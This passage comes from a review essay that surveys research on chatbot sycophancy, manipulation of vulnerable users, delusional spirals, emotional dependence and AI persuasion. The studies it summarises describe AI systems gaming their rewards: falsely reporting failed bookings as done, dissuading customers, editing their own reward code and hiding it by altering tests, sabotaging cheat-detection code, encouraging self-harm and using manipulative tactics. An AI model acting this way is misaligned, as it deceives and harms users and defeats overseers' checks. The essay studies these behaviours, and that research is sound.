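One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This improved the model's scores on the published tests, but even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data, the model still encouraged harmful plans in therapy conversations. A company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked. A plausible reason it failed is that the safety examples covered other situations, so the model could follow them and still exploit the users who rewarded it.

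The other remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot learned from them. Williams and colleagues tried giving this judge a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was consistently best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The chatbot then learned to discourage customers from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in such weather. A judge can easily miss this, because a considerate assistant might ask the same question.

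In therapy talk and political questions, the judge easily recognised the finished model's harmful answers, but the model had already become harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the judge had let through. The judge was more useful for detecting the problem afterwards than for preventing it. However, detection required conversations like the ones used in training, which a company has but outside testers usually lack.

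### How the behaviour does on the four tests

This is closer to deliberate manipulation than the indiscriminate flattery of GPT-4o, but no single setting passes all four tests.

The model adapted its influence to the user. Williams and colleagues tested it on two users whose descriptions differed only in character traits. It encouraged the dependent user and gave the independent one proper advice.

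Concealment is clearest in booking help, where a false report of success earns a good rating only as long as the customer believes it. But that setting had no vulnerable minority to single out. In therapy talk, the model encourages users openly, though they cannot see that other people get different advice. When the researchers confronted a model about this difference, it tended either to end the conversation or to admit that it tailored its replies, an admission that a manipulator protecting its influence would be unlikely to make.

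It is harder to say whether the influence served a goal. Training reinforced the behaviour because it raised the reward, but the finished model may only have learned a habit of encouraging people who seem dependent. It would then give the same answers as a model with the goal of winning approval, and one or two exchanges are too few to tell them apart.

The choice of means raises a similar difficulty. When the filter blocked false reports, the chatbot turned to dissuasion, but this shift happened over many rounds of training, as the algorithm reinforced whatever still earned good ratings. The researchers did not see any model try one approach on a customer, watch it fail and try another. They did experiment with conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the resulting models were not noticeably more harmful than those trained on short conversations.

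The best evidence of planning comes from a model trained on a user population that was 10 percent vulnerable users. The researchers asked it to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it also proposed to manipulate or deceive them. In rare cases it gave a harmful motive and did not mention the user's welfare. Taken at face value, this reasoning shows intent, but the model had not written out any reasoning during training, and what a model writes in a scratchpad does not always reflect how it reaches its answer. Williams and colleagues call the model's reasoning motivated, meaning that it justifies whatever training has rewarded, and they draw no firm conclusion about intent. In the terms of Carroll and colleagues' earlier paper on manipulation, the experiment shows an incentive turning into behaviour but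 does not establish intent.

### Competing for customers and votes

Williams and colleagues built the weakness into their simulated users, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did not set up their simulated audiences to reward dishonesty. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, each of whom compared two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version of the method, also on the audience's comments about both messages. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

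Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found one, before training and after the version of training that included the comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
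| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most only slightly. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, reflects a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. Winning and deceiving also did not consistently increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but beat the untrained model's only 50.5 percent of the time, while Llama's posts won more often and contained less disinformation.

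Still, these models became somewhat less honest just by learning what an audience liked. In the one case where El and Zou compared the simulated audience's taste with that of real people, the two matched. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. However, everyone in the audience got the same messages, so the models were not singling out vulnerable users.

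### Whether the misconduct spreads

If a model manipulates people only in situations where training rewarded manipulation, a company can look for those situations and change the incentive. A model that became generally deceptive would be a much bigger problem. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviors carried over consistently between variations of the same setting, such as therapy conversations involving different kinds of harmful wishes, and often between the four settings too. But all four settings involved users whose ratings the model could exploit, and the published tests, which covered other things, mostly showed no change.

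In an Anthropic study a few months earlier, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learned mild forms of cheating would go on to more serious ones. They trained it on a series of tasks that it could cheat on. Early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics and praising poor work, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it an unfamiliar task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also altered tests that would have exposed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 attempts. Williams and colleagues point out that the result took a carefully designed sequence of tasks and that the worst behaviour was very rare. The sequence also included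 tampering with a checklist, so the experiment doesn't show that flattery alone leads to tampering with rewards.

A cruder kind of cheating had wider effects. In November 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks chosen because these tricks worked on them. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

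The spread to other bad behaviour largely stopped when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, even though it went on cheating. This suggests that a model generalises from what its behaviour implies about its character, and that learning to do something it treats as wrong may lead it to do other wrong things. Flattery is a much weaker sign of bad character than sabotaging a test, so the result gives only limited reason to expect sycophancy to spread in the same way.

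Two studies from 2026 tested sycophancy directly and got different results. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen kinds of bad example, including about 10,000 sycophantic answers. They then measured other kinds of misbehaviour on subjects that the training had not covered, and expressed each change as a fraction of the largest increase possible for that model. Averaged over the eight models, sycophancy training increased five other behaviours, including deception, abuse and discrimination, by 0.33 of that maximum. An increase of that size would take a model that had misbehaved in 10 percent of its answers to about 40 percent (0.10 + 0.33 × 0.90). Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the content of the answers caused the increase, not fine-tuning in general.

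In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models from OpenAI and Alibaba on examples that sided with users' stated views. The sycophancy barely spread to other misbehavior, with scores for lying, untruthful answers, compliance with harmful requests and hostile opinions rising by less than five percentage points.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. A shift of 0.33 can be fairly small in percentage points when a behaviour is already common. For example, it would take a model from deceiving in 55 percent of test cases to deceiving in about 70 percent. Domingues and colleagues also chose the most blatant version of each dataset they could find. If models generalise from behaviour they treat as wrong, training on blatant flattery should change their other behaviour more than training on polite agreement.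 Nobody has yet tested that explanation by varying only how blatant the sycophancy is.

Domingues and colleagues' result also has limits. They trained each model only once per dataset, and their AI judges agreed only moderately with a human about what counted as deception. The two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, changed little overall across the thirteen datasets, apart from a large rise in Gemma's deception score. These two hardly became more sycophantic when trained on sycophancy, so their results don't show whether sycophancy would spread to other behaviors in newer models.

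Other evidence also suggests that agreeableness and dishonesty can occur separately. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that sycophancy can pass easily from one model to another through training data that looks neutral, but it also cites studies of models' internal workings in which the pattern of activity for sycophancy is independent of the one for truthfulness. However, *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites an experiment in which honest behaviour fell by more than 20 percent when only 1 percent of the training samples were misaligned, though those samples were not specifically sycophantic.

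Baek and colleagues raise a further doubt about tests for misconduct in general. Their sycophantic models became better at detecting signs that they were being tested, without becoming much more misaligned. They suggest that some apparent scheming is really sycophancy towards researchers, in which a model produces the misbehaviour that a test seems designed to elicit. They don't claim to have ruled out real scheming, but if they are even partly right, a sycophantic model could look more dangerous in a test than it would be with ordinary users.

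### From simulated users to commercial chatbots

Meta has run the closest real-world counterpart to these experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to win "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users leave on about one in a thousand of the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They first trained a separate model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the Llama model, giving these predictions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in the reward, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Finally, they released each version to real users, who sent it at least a million prompts.

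Hearts rose by 9.7 percent at the lower weight on the heart reward and 28 percent at the higher one. The helpfulness score fell by 4 and 16 percent respectively, and the safety score fell too. The chatbot became more cheerful. It also began to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7 percent of replies from the version without the heart reward and 2.8 percent from the version with the higher weight. The two heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

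This is a harmless case of reward hacking in a real product. Training reinforced behavior that raised the signal, even though that behavior hurried people out of the conversation, which a chatbot that wanted company would not do. Han and colleagues suggest trying return visits as a signal in future work.

Han and colleagues did not report any manipulation of vulnerable users, but they would probably have missed it. They read sample conversations and measured how positive the replies were, and they acknowledge that these methods can overlook subtler changes. If a chatbot misbehaved with only 2 percent of users, most samples would look fine. Some conditions that could encourage manipulation were also present. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship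 support and companionship, where emotionally dependent users are likely to be.

The assumption that some real users reward harmful answers is fairly safe. In Anthropic's data, conversations with the potential to disempower users got more thumbs up than average. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trust sycophantic models more and prefer their answers, and warns that this positive feedback can make models even more sycophantic. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known early cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This pattern is suggestive, but these platforms offer companionship and so attract lonely people, who might have come to harm with a differently trained chatbot too.

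It is less certain that commercial training pushes hard enough to produce manipulation. Williams and colleagues' main runs rewarded only user satisfaction and continued until satisfaction stopped rising. OpenAI's thumbs signal and Meta's hearts were each one of several signals, so a manipulative answer could also score lower on helpfulness and safety. The experiments may understate the risk in other ways, because they used small models, short conversations and a simple algorithm, while companies have larger models, more data about each user and better training methods. Williams and colleagues expect stronger methods to make manipulation more effective.

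Approval may also matter less for sycophancy than the experiments imply. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in open models. Much of it was already present after the initial training on text and the fine-tuning on example answers, and later preference training often added little. The paper concludes that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than people's taste for flattery. This weakens the case against approval training in particular, but not the training claim, which also covers other kinds of training. The finding may not fully apply to products like GPT-4o, because preference training on fixed datasets differs from training on millions of live reactions.

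The evidence for the training claim is therefore strongest for the mildest behaviour. Training on real users' reactions made Meta's chatbot say needless goodbyes, and it probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Models have learned to deceive for approval in simulations, including El and Zou's, where nobody had designed the audience to reward deception. They have learned to single out vulnerable people only where researchers supplied both the vulnerable users and the signs identifying them. A company could test whether its own chatbot does this by repeating Williams and colleagues' comparison, giving it the same question once with a dependent user's profile and once with an independent user's.

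## How conversations draw people in, and how often

A chatbot can do harm without targeting anyone. Over a long conversation, small agreements can build on each other until the user believes something that no single reply would have persuaded them of.

Usually the user first offers an idea, often tentatively, and the chatbot agrees and expands on it. The user takes this as a second opinion, although it is based on little more than what the user just typed. The user then returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot builds on that. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found this pattern among people who feared persecution. When these users described coincidences and technical glitches, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users asked whether they were crazy, treated each answer as proof, and went from a first suspicion to believing they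 were targets of organised stalking and elaborate surveillance.

### How a perfect reasoner can spiral

These users did not necessarily reason badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She considers one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous, and at first gives each answer a 50 percent chance. In the simulation, vaccines are safe.

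In each round, she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then draws two facts. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60 percent chance of being reassuring and a 40 percent chance of being alarming. If vaccines were dangerous, the chances would be reversed. The chatbot reports one fact, and she updates her belief. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary.

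She updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by the probability of the reply if they are, divided by its probability if they are not. She assumes the chatbot picks headlines at random, so an alarming one multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One alarming reply raises her belief from 50 to 60 percent, three raise it to 77 percent and six to 92 percent. Once she has heard twelve more alarming replies than reassuring ones, her belief exceeds 99 percent, the paper's threshold for a catastrophic spiral.

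Suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic and she happens to voice the worry first. It replies with an alarming headline, which makes her more confident in the worry and more likely to voice it again. If she had started with the opposite opinion, she would probably have ended up believing the truth, for equally bad reasons. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but half the users spiralled with a fully sycophantic one. Even when only 10 percent of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

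An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. The table shows the chance, calculated from the paper's settings, that the next reply will support the false belief.

| Chatbot | If she voices the false belief | If she voices the true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Always sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 16% |
| Always sycophantic, may invent facts | 100% | 0% |

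The truthful sycophant can support the false belief whenever at least one of the two headlines is alarming, which happens 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). While the user is undecided, this does no harm on average, because she voices the true belief just as often and then hears mostly reassuring news. Once she is more than about 71 percent sure of the false belief, she voices it so often that most replies support it. Three alarming headlines in a row are enough to make her that sure. In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals less common but did not eliminate them.

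Warning the user also helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues gave her full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy and let her estimate from its replies how often it was flattering her. Spirals became much rarer. But when between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common with a chatbot that could invent facts than with an impartial one. Above 50 percent, the flattery was so obvious that she stopped trusting the chatbot. For a warned user, a sycophantic chatbot that could only state true facts was more dangerous than one that could invent them, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

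The chatbot in this model only supports whatever opinion the user has just expressed, so a spiral alone is not evidence of a plan. The model is less useful for estimating how often real people spiral, because its settings are arbitrary and its simulated user has no other source of information. She is most like someone who has stopped talking to other people. A real person can ask a friend or, as Allan Brooks did, another chatbot, and so could resist better than this user, whom Chandra and colleagues treat as an upper limit on resistance.

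### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of real spirals. It covers 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. A Gemini model checked every message for 28 features. On a sample of 560 labels, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time.

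Users expressed delusional ideas in 15.5 percent of their messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of theirs, attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent. The sycophancy figure is probably too high, because it includes replies that summarise what the user has said, which a good listener also does. But the chatbots often went beyond summarising. When one user suggested that an inability to feel stillness might prevent an AI from being sentient, the chatbot called this a "huge potential angle" for AI research and philosophy.

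Some of these habits were associated with longer conversations. After either side declared romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. When users declared such interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to declare it within the next three messages. Someone who is falling in love with a chatbot will probably write more anyway, and here the chatbot was following the user's lead, so this pattern may not be a technique for keeping people talking, though it could look like one.

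The logs also contained 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and one of the 19 people died by suicide. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56 percent of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to about 10 percent. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in response to only 17 percent. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17 and 33 percent.

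Most of the same team analysed the logs again in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026). They estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of further delusional messages from either side, and how quickly the effect faded. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but it faded fast. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest effect overall was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that it would write another, and raised the odds of one from the user by about half.

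This complicates the usual explanation that sycophancy alone is responsible. A chatbot that only mirrored its user would drop a delusion when the user did, but one that also stays consistent with its own earlier messages will keep bringing the delusion back, which could look like the chatbot is pursuing a goal. This consistency may also partly explain why a new conversation helped Brooks when dozens of requests for a reality check in the old one had not.

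Like other studies based on timing, the analysis can't rule out a common cause. A model with no influence from chatbot to user fitted the logs much worse, but a sleepless night or the start of a manic episode could also make a user's messages, and in turn the chatbot's replies, more delusional for hours. Everyone in the sample had come to harm, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often similar conversations end well. Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment that deliberately drew people into delusions could settle the question of influence, but would be unethical.

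### Loneliness and dependence

Researchers can ethically run experiments on milder effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The people who used it most ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial levels on these measures.

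This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues did randomly assign people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. At a given amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed, whereas they should have been the most dependent if engaging design breeds dependence. The advantages of voice faded with heavier use, however. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Brooks at his worst spent more than ten hours a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people like him.

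Such people are a small minority. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), part of the same project, analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on cause. The researchers changed the internal activity of a Llama model to make it act more or less eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned people to different versions. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the versions that avoided a relationship, those that sought one raised participants' sadness at the end of conversations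 by 6 points on a 100-point scale and their reliance on the model by almost 3.

Over the same weeks, participants came to enjoy the friendly versions less. In the first session they rated them 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve psychological or social health. Attachment that grows while enjoyment declines is an early sign of dependence, though a small one here. Because enjoyment declined, ratings from a first conversation, which developers often train on, overstate how much people will like a friendly chatbot later. Moderately friendly versions were the most appealing, and the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat friendly.

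A single conversation can also change whom people want to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only those who had wanted the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever they had originally wanted. In new results from the four-week ChatGPT trial, daily conversations moved people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the topics were personal.

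There are few longer studies. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had stayed strongly involved with the chatbots reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The associations were small, and the researchers measured time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have come first and kept people at home.

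Other trials found no harm, and some evidence points to benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when people felt heard. Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which a chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than being on a waiting list did, but that chatbot was designed for therapy, unlike GPT-4o.

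### How common the harms are

Sharma and colleagues made the largest attempt to count harmful conversations, analyzing 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The researchers looked for these signs in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so the second group is not simply a part of the first.

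If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates as Claude, it would have 76,000 severe cases and 48,000 cases of apparent distortion every day. These are counts of conversations, so one badly affected person could account for dozens. But the researchers could see only what users revealed in a single conversation, so they consider their rates of actual distortion a likely lower bound.

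Few of these cases necessarily involved psychosis. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion were most often about what another person thought or felt, as when Claude declared that someone the user knew was clearly a narcissist. Claude usually misled people by validating what they already believed or by giving precise answers to unanswerable questions. It rarely invented facts, which fits Chandra and colleagues' result that stopping a chatbot from doing so would not be enough.

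OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for users instead of conversations. It reports that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent, some of whom are also in the other two groups, may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These figures don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the users' condition.

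OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. If its software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, which is most of the reported rate for psychosis and mania.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate how many people become psychotic in connection with AI. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of it, without telling them the subject in advance. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent knew about 150 people well enough to notice, which gives a total of 623,400 people and about one case per 8,000. He rounded this to one in 10,000 a year. As a check, he asked the same respondents how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers roughly matched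 the known rates.

He could classify 60 of the cases from the descriptions.

| Condition as described by the respondent | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness before using AI | 19 |
| Had other major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| Had no known risk factors and developed odd ideas, but remained mostly normal | 16 |
| Had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic | 6 |

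Counting only the last group gives a rate of about one person in 100,000 a year. This estimate is rough because it uses only six cases and depends on what friends notice and who reads the blog. About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. If the two rates held for all of them, there would be 80,000 cases a year under the loose definition and 8,000 under the strict one.

### Whether they would have become ill anyway

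By OpenAI's estimate, about 560,000 of the same 800 million users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, seven times Alexander's loose estimate for a whole year. OpenAI's figure counts people with symptoms and Alexander's counts new cases, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, sceptics would expect OpenAI's to be higher. Psychosis and suicide long predate chatbots, and a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are ill for other reasons, some of whom will talk to it about their delusions.

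Press reports cannot correct for this, because journalists look for striking cases and don't write about users who stayed well. Chandra and colleagues note that the Human Line Project, the support group that supplied many of the 19 logs, had documented almost 300 cases, and that reports had linked spirals to at least 14 deaths. These figures show that there are cases to explain, but not that the rate is higher than it would have been without chatbots.

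The content of the delusions doesn't show whether chatbots caused them either. About half of the 19 logs involved the idea that AI was sentient, which users could hardly have picked up without AI. But people have long built new technology into their delusions. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of a patient who believed that invisible wires connected her bed to an "influencing machine". Radio and television later featured in delusions they had not necessarily caused.

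The objection is strongest for the people in the first row of Alexander's table, who were already psychotic. It is weaker for those who only had risk factors, because a vulnerable person may stay well for years until something triggers an episode. Alexander suggests how a chatbot could do this. Believing that one is the Messiah is exciting, excitement makes it harder to sleep, and in people prone to mania, lost sleep can bring on an episode that strengthens the belief. The predisposition and the chatbot would then both be causes.

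Brandon Estrella, the marketer who credits GPT-4o with saving his life, can't know what he would have done without it. People who blame chatbots for harm face the same difficulty. Fang and colleagues do cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots can play a role in suicide prevention. If Estrella is right, his story counts in the companies' favour when weighing harm against benefit. It also supports the route claim, since a conversation that can talk someone out of suicide can change what people do about the most serious matters.

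Someone who is already ill can act on what a chatbot writes, so chatbots could cause harm even if they don't make healthy people ill. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe in 2025 that he was trapped in a false universe. According to Chandra and colleagues, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. Whatever caused the delusion, the advice apparently affected what he did.

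Sharma and colleagues found everyday conversations in which users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". They found evidence in 0.018 percent of conversations that users had acted against their own values. The chatbot's words clearly made a difference in these cases, because the users sent them. But the users had asked for the drafts, and it may be much harder to lead people towards goals they did not choose.

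The evidence that chatbots cause harm is therefore weaker for the more serious harms. Randomised trials show that a friendlier chatbot makes people somewhat more attached to it, and that talking to an AI about personal matters makes people more inclined to do so again. For psychosis and suicide, the only evidence is logs, testimony and timing. This evidence makes it likely that chatbots worsened some people's delusions, and plausible that a few of those people would otherwise have stayed well, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

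OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty with data it already holds. It replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, on a date users did not choose, so a sudden change at that point in how many users showed signs of psychosis would be hard to attribute to the kind of people who use chatbots. Moore and colleagues have asked companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with outside researchers, who could then make similar comparisons.

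## Whether agreeing with people shows that they can be led

Allan Brooks felt destined for something greater long before ChatGPT agreed with him. ChatGPT suggested many of the steps he took, but the hope behind them was his own. This is the main gap in the open-route reading, because a sycophant pushes people further in a direction they have already taken, while a manipulator has to steer them towards an end of its own that many of them will not share.

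Amplifying opinions and steering them towards a chosen side have different effects on people who start on the other side. Suppose people rate a proposal from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). Amplifying moves someone at 60 up to 80 and someone at 40 down to 20. Steering towards support moves both of them up, so the second person has to change sides. A chatbot that only amplifies can therefore have a large effect on how firmly people hold their views without controlling which side they take. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, for example, a sycophantic chatbot could make users sure of a falsehood or of the truth, depending largely on which they voiced first.

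If chatbots could only amplify, a misaligned AI would depend on finding users who already wanted what it wanted.

### Persuading people in a chosen direction

Persuasion experiments test whether an AI can steer people, because the researchers choose which way it will push before the conversation starts. The largest is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised agreement with its assigned position by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up to the first of the three experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

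The models were most persuasive when they were instructed to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which counts against the idea that AI persuades people by finding their weak spots. But the researchers tailored the arguments using a short statement of the person's opinion and, in some versions, a few demographic details. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation has far more information about the person.

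The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. The two were about the same size, so the difference probably came from the later stages of training. OpenAI's March 2025 update, the one before the notorious April update, was already sycophantic. An ordinary product update seems to have made GPT-4o better at persuading people, but Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed, so nobody outside the company can say whether the flattery and the persuasiveness had the same cause.

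Several of the same researchers then compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. A chatbot that only amplified people's existing views would have made these opponents more opposed.

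The AI models' advantage seems to have come from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

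When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. These effects came from a single conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes. The experiment can't show what an AI with a fixed aim could do in 300 hours, which is how long Brooks talked to ChatGPT.

### Manipulative means and whether they work

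Persuading people with facts is not manipulation, even when the facts are one-sided, so these studies leave open whether manipulative methods work better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured separately how often a model used such methods and how often people changed their minds. It reports nine experiments using Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, a choice between two investment funds and a choice between two health supplements.

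Two groups talked to models with hidden goals. The first group's model had instructions not to deceive, and the second's had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A third group read information cards that favoured one side. The table gives the percentage of people whose views shifted in the intended direction, calculated from the paper's counts. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or leaning that way and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Switched sides" covers people who started leaning the other way.

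| Subject | Change | Cards | Hidden goal only | Goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Public policy | Switched sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Investment funds | Strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Investment funds | Switched sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health supplements | Strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health supplements | Switched sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |

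The two kinds of change have different thresholds, so the table is best read along each row. On policy, the model's advantage over the cards was larger among people it had to turn around than among people who already leaned its way. On investments, its advantage was similar in both groups. On supplements, the model without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards, perhaps because its safety training made it stiff and repetitive on health. The table gives no sign that steering is harder than amplifying, at least on questions where people have little at stake.

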